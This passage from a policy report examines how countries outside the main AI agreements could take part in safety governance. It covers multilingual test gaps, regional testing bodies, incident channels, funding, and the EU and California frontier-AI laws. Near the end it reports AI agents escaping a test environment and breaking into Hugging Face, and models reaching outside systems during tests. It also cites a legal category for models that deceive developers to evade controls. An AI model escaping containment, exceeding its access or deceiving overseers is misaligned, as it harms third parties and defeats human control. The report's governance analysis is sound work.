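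*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that models are generally safer in English. The researchers collected 1.9 million responses from commercial models in ten languages, asking every question ten times. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22 percent of the time in English and 12 percent in Bengali. The researchers checked whether Grok had misunderstood the other languages, and found that this explained very little of the difference. OpenAI's models, by contrast, often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

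Many of the 22 configurations are the same model with different settings, so they provide less evidence than 22 separate models would. But a second set of questions produced a similar number of reversals. A model's safety in a given language seems to depend a great deal on who made it. A government therefore can't assume that its citizens are less protected than Americans, or equally protected, without testing the particular model in its citizens' language.

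Zhang and colleagues also found that models were less predictable in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. The institutes' joint tests mostly relied on a single run, so they could have missed some failures.

### Translation misses some of the danger

Most multilingual safety tests are first written in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes a collection of more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages, found that prompts adapted to local circumstances exposed failures that plain translations missed. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Inside the models it examined, harmful requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns associated with harmful requests in English. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't prove that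 the weak connection causes the failures.

How dangerous an AI model's answer is can also depend on where it is used. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that would be of little use to a criminal elsewhere might be a real help. The Forum says that tests for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and advanced cyber risks are especially concentrated in English, and that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

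Automated grading doesn't solve the shortage of experts. Countries with few specialists have the most reason to rely on it, but it may be least reliable in their languages. In the institutes' first multilingual test, an AI grader disagreed with human graders on 19 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. In the test of agents, the two AI graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task.

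Membership affects which languages get tested, because the institutes chose languages that someone on their own staff could read fluently. Kenya could offer Kiswahili, but no member came from a country where most people speak Amharic, Burmese or Quechua. A serious weakness in one of those languages could go unnoticed for years and harm people anywhere, for example if a model helped someone make a weapon.

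### What else could go wrong without them?

Incident records are also thinner outside the English-speaking world. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Human editors review each case, but their coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent events. The OECD's monitor, which searches the news automatically in several languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026. The two use different methods, so language can't explain the whole difference. Developers and regulators who learn from the English record will still see few of the AI failures that occur in languages such as Hausa or Khmer.

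Developers might also move to countries outside the agreements to escape their rules, but this seems less urgent. OpenAI's Stargate project has data-centre partnerships in countries including Argentina, India and the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI is an American company and must obey American law wherever it builds. A developer that also moved its headquarters would still need advanced chips, and Nvidia alone had about 90 percent of the market for the main type in late 2024, according to UNCTAD. The danger would grow if developers could train a frontier model without a large supply of the newest chips.

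Finally, countries may ignore rules they had no part in making. UNCTAD warns that under-representation could cause global AI governance to fail, partly because rules written without developing countries may overlook the mining, manufacturing and data work they do for the AI industry. Money-laundering rules show that governments will follow standards they didn't write if the penalty for refusing is severe enough. AI agreements carry no such penalty, so they depend more on governments' willingness to comply.

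But giving a government a seat doesn't guarantee that it will represent its people. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence in 35 of the 135 countries it studied that the government had misused AI. Speakers of a minority language may need protection from their own government as well as from foreign companies.

### Would a small club be safer?

There is a strong case for limiting an agreement on frontier AI to a few countries, and nothing above shows that every country must belong. The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments came from only six countries, and the United States and China have most of the leading developers. An agreement among those six countries could therefore cover most of the catastrophic risk from building new models. In the earlier example with ten frontier developers, each developer outside the agreement added a lot to the danger, but leaving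 out a country with no frontier developer adds nothing to that danger.

A small group of countries should also find it easier to agree. Treaties negotiated by more countries have tended to have less effect, and the ozone regime succeeded by starting with the main producers. New members bring their own priorities, which take time away from frontier safety. A small group could also deal with the language problem by itself, because a developer can hire Swahili speakers whether or not Tanzania has joined.

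The claim about speed is the weakest part of this case. A club needs both the United States and China to cover enough of the risk, so it would have to deal with their rivalry. The London think tank Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. It concludes that an enforceable agreement is not politically possible for either country at present. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for incidents, but that agreement is unenforceable. Adding 180 other countries is unlikely to make negotiations easier, but leaving them out doesn't remove the main obstacle.

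Open-weight models also weaken the case for a club. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, its home government can prevent the release, so a small club may be enough. Afterwards, people anywhere can copy the model, change it and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't recall it. Only the authorities where someone is using it can then investigate or intervene. A club could restrict the release of dangerous models, but it would have to recognise the danger beforehand, and its tests are mostly in English.

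Open weights also help the countries that are left out. A university in Dhaka could test an open-weight model in Bengali without asking its developer, as the institutes did in their first joint tests. If developers stopped publishing weights, these countries would be safer from misuse of the models but would find it harder to check the models their citizens use.

Many harms arise when people use AI, and a club of countries is badly placed to notice them. The joint test shows that hiring speakers of other languages would only partly help, because testers also need to know which country's rules apply. Canada's institute handled Cantonese. Its staff wrote the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts stopped working as tests. One was about breaching the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The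 Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016.

The best size for an agreement therefore depends on its purpose. A small club that includes both leading powers could largely restrain the development of dangerous models. Finding out how released models fail requires people in many more countries, but they could test models and report incidents without their governments having a vote on what Anthropic or DeepSeek may train. Their work would make AI safer, but it would not by itself make the regime inclusive, because their countries would still have no say in the rules.

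### Countries want different things from AI rules

If more countries get a say, they won't all ask for the same kind of safety. *Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes Europe's approach as centred on rights and risk, and America's as decentralised and market-led. China and several other Asian countries combine state control with public safety and national development. The paper finds more emphasis in the Global South on access to technology, fair development and control over data.

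Governments' laws partly support this. By 2024, according to Stanford HAI, sub-Saharan African governments had adopted 71 measures requiring some data to stay within national borders, compared with 66 in Europe and Central Asia and three in North America. African governments evidently care about who controls their data, even where they can do little to regulate the models that use it.

The disagreement over human rights at the first UN Dialogue was not simply between rich and poor countries. The statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, as EJIL: Talk! observed. Japan also left out human rights. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, joined the EU and Australia in calling for them. A bloc as large as the Group of 77 can include only what all its members will accept, so the omission of human rights from its statement is weak evidence of what most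 of them want.

The theme participants shared most widely was access to the technology and the ability to set conditions on that access. The developing-country chapter of WFEO-CEIT's 2024 collection covers similar priorities, mainly poverty, health, infrastructure and training.

But access and safety are more closely linked than the negotiating blocs suggest. The Global Center on AI Governance found government-led projects on local-language technology and cultural inclusion in 52 countries, but few countries require developers to adapt their systems to local conditions. If access spreads faster than testing in local languages, millions more people will use models whose safeguards nobody has checked in their language.

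## What would the countries now left out need in order to take a real part?

These countries mostly lack long-term staff: nurses and linguists who can test a chatbot in the languages their neighbours speak, officials who know whom to call when a test goes badly, and negotiators who return the following year. Employing them is not expensive by the AI industry's standards. Governments, development banks and companies have announced large sums for AI in poorer countries, but mostly to help people use AI, and much of the money has not yet arrived.

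### A wrong recipe in Chichewa

A hypothetical case shows where the gaps are. Chichewa is the most widely spoken language in Malawi, and people also speak it in Zambia and Mozambique. Suppose that Malawi has nobody whose job is to test AI models, and that many Malawians use a foreign chatbot. A mother whose baby has diarrhoea asks it in Chichewa how to make a rehydration drink. The usual home recipe is a litre of clean water with six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt. The chatbot always gives the right recipe in English, but one in 50 of its Chichewa answers recommends half a tablespoon of salt, three times the correct amount. A drink that salty can be dangerous for a dehydrated baby.

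Somebody first has to notice the error. The mother has no reason to doubt the answer, and a nurse who sees the baby get worse will probably blame the diarrhoea. The developer may have a record of the conversation, but would need staff or software able to spot one wrong word in Chichewa. Developers carry out many safety assessments of their own models (UN News, 2026), so if the developer misses the error, there may be no second check.

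If the nurse hears the same story from two mothers and tries the question herself, she will almost certainly get the correct recipe. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once, she would have to ask 149 times, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. A professional tester could do that in an afternoon, but a nurse with patients to see doesn't have the time.

If she does catch the error, it isn't obvious whom she should tell. She can press the app's feedback button or write to the health ministry, which has no contact at the company. She can also submit the case to a public incident database, which can't make anyone respond. A computer emergency team might take her call, but such teams deal with cyberattacks, and poor countries have few of them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries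 have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The developer then has to reproduce the error and fix it. It may well do this quickly, since nobody at an AI company wants to harm babies and a simple instruction to the model might be enough. But it has no duty to reply to Malawi, and its engineers have a long list of faults that affect more customers. If 100,000 people a year ask the question, the chatbot gives out about 2,000 wrong recipes a year, so a three-month delay means nearly 500 more.

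Finally, someone has to check that the fix worked and warn others. Another 149 correct answers would show only that the error rate is probably below 2 percent, and it would take about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. Zambia and Mozambique also need to know about the error, as do local companies whose own apps run on the same model, but no one has the job of telling them.

### One testing body for several countries

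The nurse needed a tester for one question, but a health ministry would want to check far more than that before recommending a chatbot to the public. Asking 500 common medical questions 149 times each would produce 74,500 answers. A health worker who spent two minutes judging each answer would need about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. Asking each question only ten times would cut this to about a month, but would miss an error as rare as the one in the recipe about four times in five.

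Few small countries could repeat this for every new model. A regional body could do it once for all countries that share a language, and would have enough work to keep its specialists. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by Camelli and de Mooij (2026), of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recommends regional hubs with shared computing and multilingual data, and a common framework for testing frontier models.

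Medicine regulation in Africa offers two precedents. Since 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia have divided the assessment of new medicines among themselves and shared the results, and other countries in southern Africa have since joined. Each regulator still makes its own decision. The African Union took a more formal route, adopting a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019. The treaty came into force in 2021, and the agency got its first director general only in 2025. The informal arrangement started faster, but its members already had national regulators with staff and legal powers, a big advantage that AI testers would lack.

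Southeast Asia is probably closest to having a regional body for AI. In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, the region's intergovernmental association, agreed to set up an AI safety network. Singapore already has an institute that tests models and could share its methods. But a network of officials can meet for years without testing any models. It would be useful to Laos if it had a few people who read Lao and had time to grade the models' answers.

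A body of this kind need not cost much. If it employed 30 people at an average of $60,000 a year and spent another $1.2 million on everything else, it would cost $3 million a year, and six such bodies would cost $18 million. These figures are illustrative, but even three times that amount would be small next to the sums that governments discuss for AI infrastructure.

### Tests that start in the local language

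An English test translated into Chichewa might have missed the confusion between spoons. Someone who works in a Malawian clinic would know how mothers there describe a measure of salt, and would know to ask about it. The UN's scientific panel on AI recommended this approach in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, test questions developed with native speakers let countries see how a system performs in their own languages and circumstances. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that the panel also advised testing models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services.

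Some of this work has started. The UN has a programme of "local language accelerators", and Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* says about 1.2 billion people rely on poorly represented languages. Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a joint commitment, calls for open language data and for benchmarks that developers actually use. But Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's finding that data receives the least investment, although it is more reusable than anything else a country might pay for.

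Publishing a safety test's questions can make its scores misleading, because a developer can train its model to answer them even if the model still fails on slightly different questions. A regional body could publish most of its questions for others to learn from and keep a few hundred secret. It would also have to keep paying speakers of the region's languages to write new ones, because people ask about different things each year and secret questions eventually leak. Grants for language data usually pay for building a collection, so its upkeep is harder to finance.

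### Access to the models

Testing a released chatbot takes little computing. If each of the 74,500 answers in the earlier example is about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, generating the answers would cost less than $400. Paying health workers $10 an hour to grade them would cost about $25,000, more than 60 times as much.

Testers need access to both the version of a model that software developers pay for and the free app that the mother used, because the two may behave differently. They also need to know when the model changes, because last month's results may not apply to this month's version, and they need some assurance that the company won't close their accounts after a bad result. To test models before release, as the American and British institutes do under voluntary agreements, they would need a similar agreement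 with each developer, and a company has less reason to sign one with a region that brings in little revenue.

Open-weight models are easier to test, since a testing body can download one and keep a fixed copy. The body would need to own or rent computers to run it, and voluntary offers could help directly with that. At a summit on AI safety that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A pool run by several governments would probably suit testers well, because they need a lot of computing for a week and then very little. But they would have to compete for it with universities and start-ups, which a government that wants an AI industry may put first.

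### Someone who has to answer

The channel that the United States and China agreed to open in September is only for those two countries. An incident channel open to all countries could be simple. Each government would name an office, each developer would name a contact, and both would use a common form to record the model, the language, the question and the harm. The developer would acknowledge a report within a day, try to reproduce the fault within a week, and say what it had done. A shared office would then warn other countries where people speak the language or use the same model.

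Drug safety already works somewhat like this. More than 150 countries send reports of suspected side effects to a database that a centre in Uppsala, Sweden, runs for the World Health Organization. Combining the reports can reveal a side effect too rare for any one country to notice. But poorer countries send far fewer reports per person than rich ones, because busy clinics don't have time to write them. An AI reporting channel would have the same problem, and a form in English would make it worse.

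António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Bridgetown summit that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. His proposed framework for managing AI risks, which he wants governments to develop within a year, also includes independent evaluation, common approaches to testing and support for countries that can't do this work alone. Gill had described the framework beforehand as neither a treaty nor regulation. Developers could therefore ignore the channel for sharing incidents whenever it didn't suit them, such as when a fault was expensive to fix.

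Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted more than that. She agreed that an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She argued that the power to stop a service "has to be a condition of the sale". In the Chichewa case, a switch would protect babies while the developer looked for the fault, but it would also cut off everyone who was getting good advice. It would be useless without the earlier steps, because a government has to know about the error before it can switch anything off.

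### Money that has yet to arrive

*Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (Guterres, United Nations, 2025) is the most detailed plan for paying for all this. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4), and proposes a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help a group of tier 0 countries reach a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models, and adopt a national AI strategy. Split equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, the fund would provide about $11 million to $33 million each.

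The fund was still a proposal at the Bridgetown summit, 16 months later. GDN Online quotes Guterres saying he had called in February for $3 billion, the top of his range. *Objective 5.9*, the UN's public list of progress on the Global Digital Compact, shows the submission of the report as the completed milestone. The summit's call to action was for governments, companies and foundations to invest more, and it included no negotiated commitment from any of them.

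Other announcements involve larger sums but are no firmer. In April 2025 a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. The United Nations report lists it among recent announcements that were in many respects still preliminary, several with no clear source of money. Even if that fund covered all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in Nairobi in February 2026. Eight months later their officials met in Abidjan to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Whitehead (2026) reports in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* that it will start with five countries.

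The timing is bad. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes record unpaid contributions to the UN and a sharp fall in foreign aid. In January Guterres warned of the UN's "imminent financial collapse".

In his report, he looks for money that doesn't depend on aid budgets. One idea is that large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $250 million a year would require $2.5 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $500 billion at the higher rate. This is possible for the biggest platforms, but each would prefer that the others paid, which is the free-rider problem again.

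The report's models for these options mostly depend on legal obligations. One is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. In France, where it began, the charge is a tax. Another is universal service funds, which governments usually finance through compulsory levies on phone companies. The report also describes "vaccine bonds", for which donor countries make legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns these pledges into bonds that investors buy, so the money for vaccines is available at once. Investors would pay much less for the bonds if the pledges were not binding.

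Voluntary funding can be very large and last for decades. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002, even though donors choose how much to give. But the amount can be hard to predict. In November 2025, the fund sought $18 billion for its next three years, and donors pledged about $11 billion.

An interruption in funding is worse for a testing body than a small budget, because its best people will leave at the first gap. Guterres's fund would be time-limited and have an exit strategy, which makes sense for buying computers or writing a national plan, but testing never finishes because developers keep releasing models. If a testing body relies on a single donor with a 90 percent chance of renewing its grant each year, it has only about a one in three chance of getting through ten renewals without a gap.

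### What the regions and the big powers have delivered

Regional organisations have so far produced mainly documents. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, sets priorities for skills, data, investment and risk up to 2030. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to generative AI in January 2025. Latin American and Caribbean governments issued declarations on AI in Santiago in 2023 and in Montevideo in 2024, and the Montevideo declaration included a plan for working together. A small ministry can copy from these documents and save months of drafting, but none of them creates an office that can test a chatbot.

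Beyond texts, China has mostly provided training. It led the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building and had reached its third workshop on the subject by October 2025. It also helped prepare a UN-backed network of AI centres that began in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with members from 19 countries and organisations. Fudan University (2026), whose centre represents China in the network, lists Brazil, Ethiopia, Germany, India, Kenya, Senegal and the African Union among those whose institutions signed. The members plan to build a common curriculum and widen access to computing and data, but Fudan does not mention joint testing of models.

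American offers of help have changed with the administration. In September 2024 the State Department and eight technology companies promised more than $100 million for AI in developing countries, including training and computing. In 2025 the new administration closed the main American aid agency and ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. A country that had planned its testing around the first offer would have had to start again within a year.

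Companies mostly offer their own products. Boechat reports that in September 2026 Morocco's digital ministry and the French developer Mistral announced tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. The tools benefit people whom most speech software serves badly, but they give Morocco no say over how Mistral tests its models.

### Negotiators who come back

A country can also send a delegate and still not take a real part. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Their delegates had no notes from a predecessor, and many also cover trade, health and human rights. Some of these countries will send a new delegate to the second session, which opens in New York in May 2027.

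Camelli and de Mooij point out that the UN set aside no new money in its regular budget for the Dialogue, which therefore depends on voluntary contributions and on staff who already have other work. They suggest regional consultations, written submissions, remote participation and targets for balance among participants. These measures are cheap, but governments often settle the difficult wording in small groups late at night, and a delegate taking part remotely will miss those discussions. The climate talks have a voluntary fund that pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel. A similar fund could be set up for the AI talks, preferably with a rule that it pay for the same person to attend several sessions.

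Keeping experienced negotiators is harder than paying for their flights. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations. By June 2026 he was a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which published his *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. One person's career move proves little, and he may do more good there. But losing a negotiator matters less to a rich country, which has several others who know the issues.

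The countries now left out would also need a say in what the meetings are about. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had no adequate part in creating, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The UN has done better at this than the summits. Each session of the Dialogue has had one co-chair from a richer country and one from a poorer one, and the resolution that created the scientific panel allows no more than two experts of the same nationality. The panel has 40 experts, so at least 153 countries have nobody on it. This matters less for a scientific panel than for a negotiation, provided that countries without an expert can ask the panel to study something and get an answer.

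Countries now left out would gain more from influence over tests than from another seat at a conference. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks in a test of AI agents run by the international network of safety institutes, and a regional body that brought its own questions to the network could do the same. The network could also let countries outside it propose languages and risks to test, and reserve part of each joint test for their proposals.

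### Does help with using AI build the ability to govern it?

Donors tend to assume that the capacity to use AI also helps a country govern it. According to the United Nations report, the same minimum capacity should help a country try out AI in public services, write better laws and take part in international talks. The assumption has some merit. A team that adapts an open model to give farming advice in Chichewa will learn how such models fail, and could use the same skills to test other developers' models. The panel's brief similarly lists the ability to evaluate AI among the things that determine whether a country benefits from it.

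But donors mostly measure signs of use. The report praises a German training programme because more than 87 percent of its graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". A country can have a strategy and still be unable to tell whether a chatbot gives the right amount of salt for a litre of water. The report also recommends judging the proposed fund by changes in AI capability, usage and development, so a project that doubled the number of people using an untested model would look like a success.

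Even in rich countries, having a body to govern AI doesn't guarantee that its risks are assessed. Among OECD members, 83 percent have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment, according to figures from the panel's brief that Boechat cites. If governments with money and staff often don't require an assessment, poorer ones probably won't do so by themselves.

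Between April and June 2026, 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, compared with 28.8 percent in the Global North. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued at Bridgetown for speeding up adoption. Closing the gap would bring large benefits, but it would also expose more people to the wrong recipes unless testing kept pace. Donors could reserve part of each adoption grant for testers who don't work for the project. Five percent of a $10 million project would be $500,000, enough to run the 500-question test many times over.

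### Can a country criticise the donor that trains its testers?

A donor could influence the organisations it supports without making explicit demands. The United Nations report suggests that companies provide computing or training cheaply "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A testing body that relies on one company's free credits would hesitate to publish a bad result about that company's model. The same applies to governments. Fudan's centre led the planning of the capacity-building network's temporary secretariat and the drafting of its rules, so the network's first project is unlikely to be a critical test of Chinese models.

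Donors do try to buy influence elsewhere. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rises by 59 percent while it holds a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. This shows that the United States was willing to pay for influence, but not how often the recipients changed their positions.

A country that refused help couldn't test anything, so it would have no independent judgement to protect. Having several donors is better. If the United States, China, Europe and a few companies each pay a quarter of the budget, none of them can close a testing body alone, and each has some interest in seeing honest results about the others' models. A pooled fund goes further, because the money is no longer identified with any one donor. The proposed Global Fund for AI would have a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and others, including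 representatives of the countries that receive money. The ozone fund gave developing countries half the seats. Without a similar arrangement, the donors would exercise their influence together.

A testing body can also protect itself by deciding what it will publish before it knows the results. If its rules require it to publish every completed test, withholding the results for a donor's model visibly breaks those rules, and outsiders can object.

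### Do small countries gain more from a bloc or from their own seat?

Africa has 54 of the UN's 193 members, or 28 percent of the votes. A bloc of that size is hard to ignore when the General Assembly decides by majority, as it did when it appointed the scientific panel. It would also have more bargaining power as a customer. Losing Malawi's business would do a developer little harm, but the developer would be more careful with a group of countries that jointly refused to use a chatbot in their clinics until somebody had tested it. One possible starting point for such a group is Smart Africa, which eTrade for all describes as an alliance of 42 countries and organisations that promotes digital technology. Its head, Lacina Koné, told the Dialogue in Geneva that people care about their jobs, health, schools and public services, and that AI is only a tool for improving them.

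However, blocs have to agree among themselves first, and the result is often bland. The Group of 77, for example, left human rights out of its statement to the Dialogue. Large members also tend to lead, so a regional testing body in Nairobi or Lagos would begin with Kiswahili or Hausa and might not get to Chichewa for years.

A small state can sometimes do better alone. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, yet it got UN Secretary-General António Guterres, more than 250 delegates and several AI companies to spend a day on the safety of small countries. Few countries could repeat this, because it took an unusually well-known prime minister and a willing Secretary-General. The event brought attention, but countries also need money to pay testers.

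Blocs seem more useful for work that costs money or needs bargaining power, such as testing, computing and talks with developers. Countries also need their own seats so they can say what the bloc won't. A regional testing body could similarly protect members who disagree with the majority by letting any member demand a test in one of its own languages each year, whatever the majority prefers.

### What can stay voluntary

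Many of the conditions for taking part do not need a legal duty because they are coordination problems, in which everyone gains from using the same form or sharing the same questions. Others require somebody to keep paying, or to accept an unwelcome result, after the original enthusiasm has gone.

| Minimum condition | What a voluntary agreement can supply | What needs a lasting obligation |
|---|---|---|
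| A regional body able to test in members' main languages | Common methods, visiting experts | Salaries for at least ten years |
| Test questions from local speakers | Shared data and training | Money to replace old questions |
| Access to models | Accounts, computing, notice of updates | Continued access after a bad result |
| An incident channel for every state | Named contacts and a common form | A deadline for answering, and a duty to warn other countries |
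| Experienced negotiators | Regional meetings and remote participation | Travel money and permanent posts |
| A share in choosing topics, tests and experts | Joint chairs, open calls for proposals | Reserved places that the larger powers can't remove |

Voluntary agreements could supply what the middle column lists within a year or two, and some of it already exists. The items in the right-hand column require others to act even when they would rather not, so countries with neither money nor a large market can't get them just by asking.

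Funding comes first because most of the other conditions fail without it. A developer's duty to answer reports does little for a country where nobody can write them. Six regional bodies at the illustrative cost given earlier would need $180 million over ten years, less than a fifth of the smallest version of the proposed Global Fund. Governments could guarantee that sum through binding pledges like those behind the vaccine bonds. Those pledges commit donors to pay without setting rules on how to regulate vaccines, so a government that rejects every international rule on AI could still sign a similar pledge to fund AI testing in Chichewa.

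## How could voluntary agreements be given force without a treaty?

A voluntary agreement gains force when someone can detect a breach and impose consequences for it. Governments can arrange this without a treaty, and the EU and California have started by turning much of what companies promised in Seoul into law. Outside examiners, incident reports, inspections and demanding customers could add to the pressure. But most of this power belongs to the few governments with large markets or frontier developers, so these methods do more to make promises effective than to make the regime inclusive.

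### How a promise from Seoul became law

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply either way.

California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. Developers count as large if their yearly revenue is more than $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

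| Promise in Seoul | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office, but publish only a summary, and only where the risks call for it | Write one, follow it and publish it |
| Assess risks before release | Test the model and send the AI Office a report | Publish a summary of the assessment with each new frontier model |
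| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The company defines the risk it will accept | The company describes its own thresholds |
| Don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria | No equivalent |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe any use of outside assessors |
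| No penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

Both laws are in force. The EU's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties under it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

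The American laws are less secure. A Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, not yet formally introduced, would set up a federal framework and override state laws on AI model development for three years.

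Once the promise becomes law, it applies even to companies that never signed the Seoul text, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba if they offer a sufficiently powerful model in the EU. A company can also no longer escape the duty to have a framework by changing its mind.

A company can still change its framework under SB 53, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law did not stop Anthropic from removing its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 foundational but limited, and asks whether a disclosure law can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Moses adds that no California law sets a safety standard that frontier models must meet before release.

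Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the case for the law's approach of starting with structured transparency to build the evidence that future regulation will need. This is reasonable if lawmakers use the evidence, but would be less so if companies were still choosing their own thresholds after several years of reports.

For a company with a yearly revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion in the EU and about $1 million in California.

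### Examiners whom the company can't dismiss

Competent reviewers still have to compare a company's framework with its conduct. The companies' reports under the G7 code are hard to use for this because nobody checks them. Reviewers would learn more if every developer reported its results on the same tests, how long outside testers had access to the model, and which safeguards were switched on during testing.

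Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, who runs the nonprofit Partnership on AI, led the work on safe AI at the UN's first Global Dialogue. Their article, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), proposes a common baseline built from the Seoul commitments, the OECD principles, the G7 code, UNESCO's Recommendation and existing technical standards. This would give reviewers in different countries one checklist, though it wouldn't strengthen the weak texts it combines. Camelli and de Mooij suggest going further, with minimum documentation for every system and templates that let one country recognise another's assessments.

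In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. More than 100 researchers and other specialists responded with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under these conditions, no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Each company should also admit several evaluating organisations and let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

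Even under these conditions, a company that chooses its own evaluators can switch to more lenient ones the next year. Governments could prevent this by charging every large developer a fee and assigning the evaluators themselves.

California has taken a smaller step with SB 813, a law that creates a class of state-approved auditors. The criteria for approving them are due by May 2027. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability, as Moses quotes. A developer that skipped the audit would therefore have one less argument in court. On 18 September the governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to draft recommendations on making independent verification mandatory.

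### What is an incident, and who hears about it?

Events in the summer of 2026 provided a good test for any reporting rule. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached real outside systems during tests.

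It is unclear whether SB 53 would have required a report on the July break-in. Most of the law's reporting categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The EU's code is clearer because it explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches.

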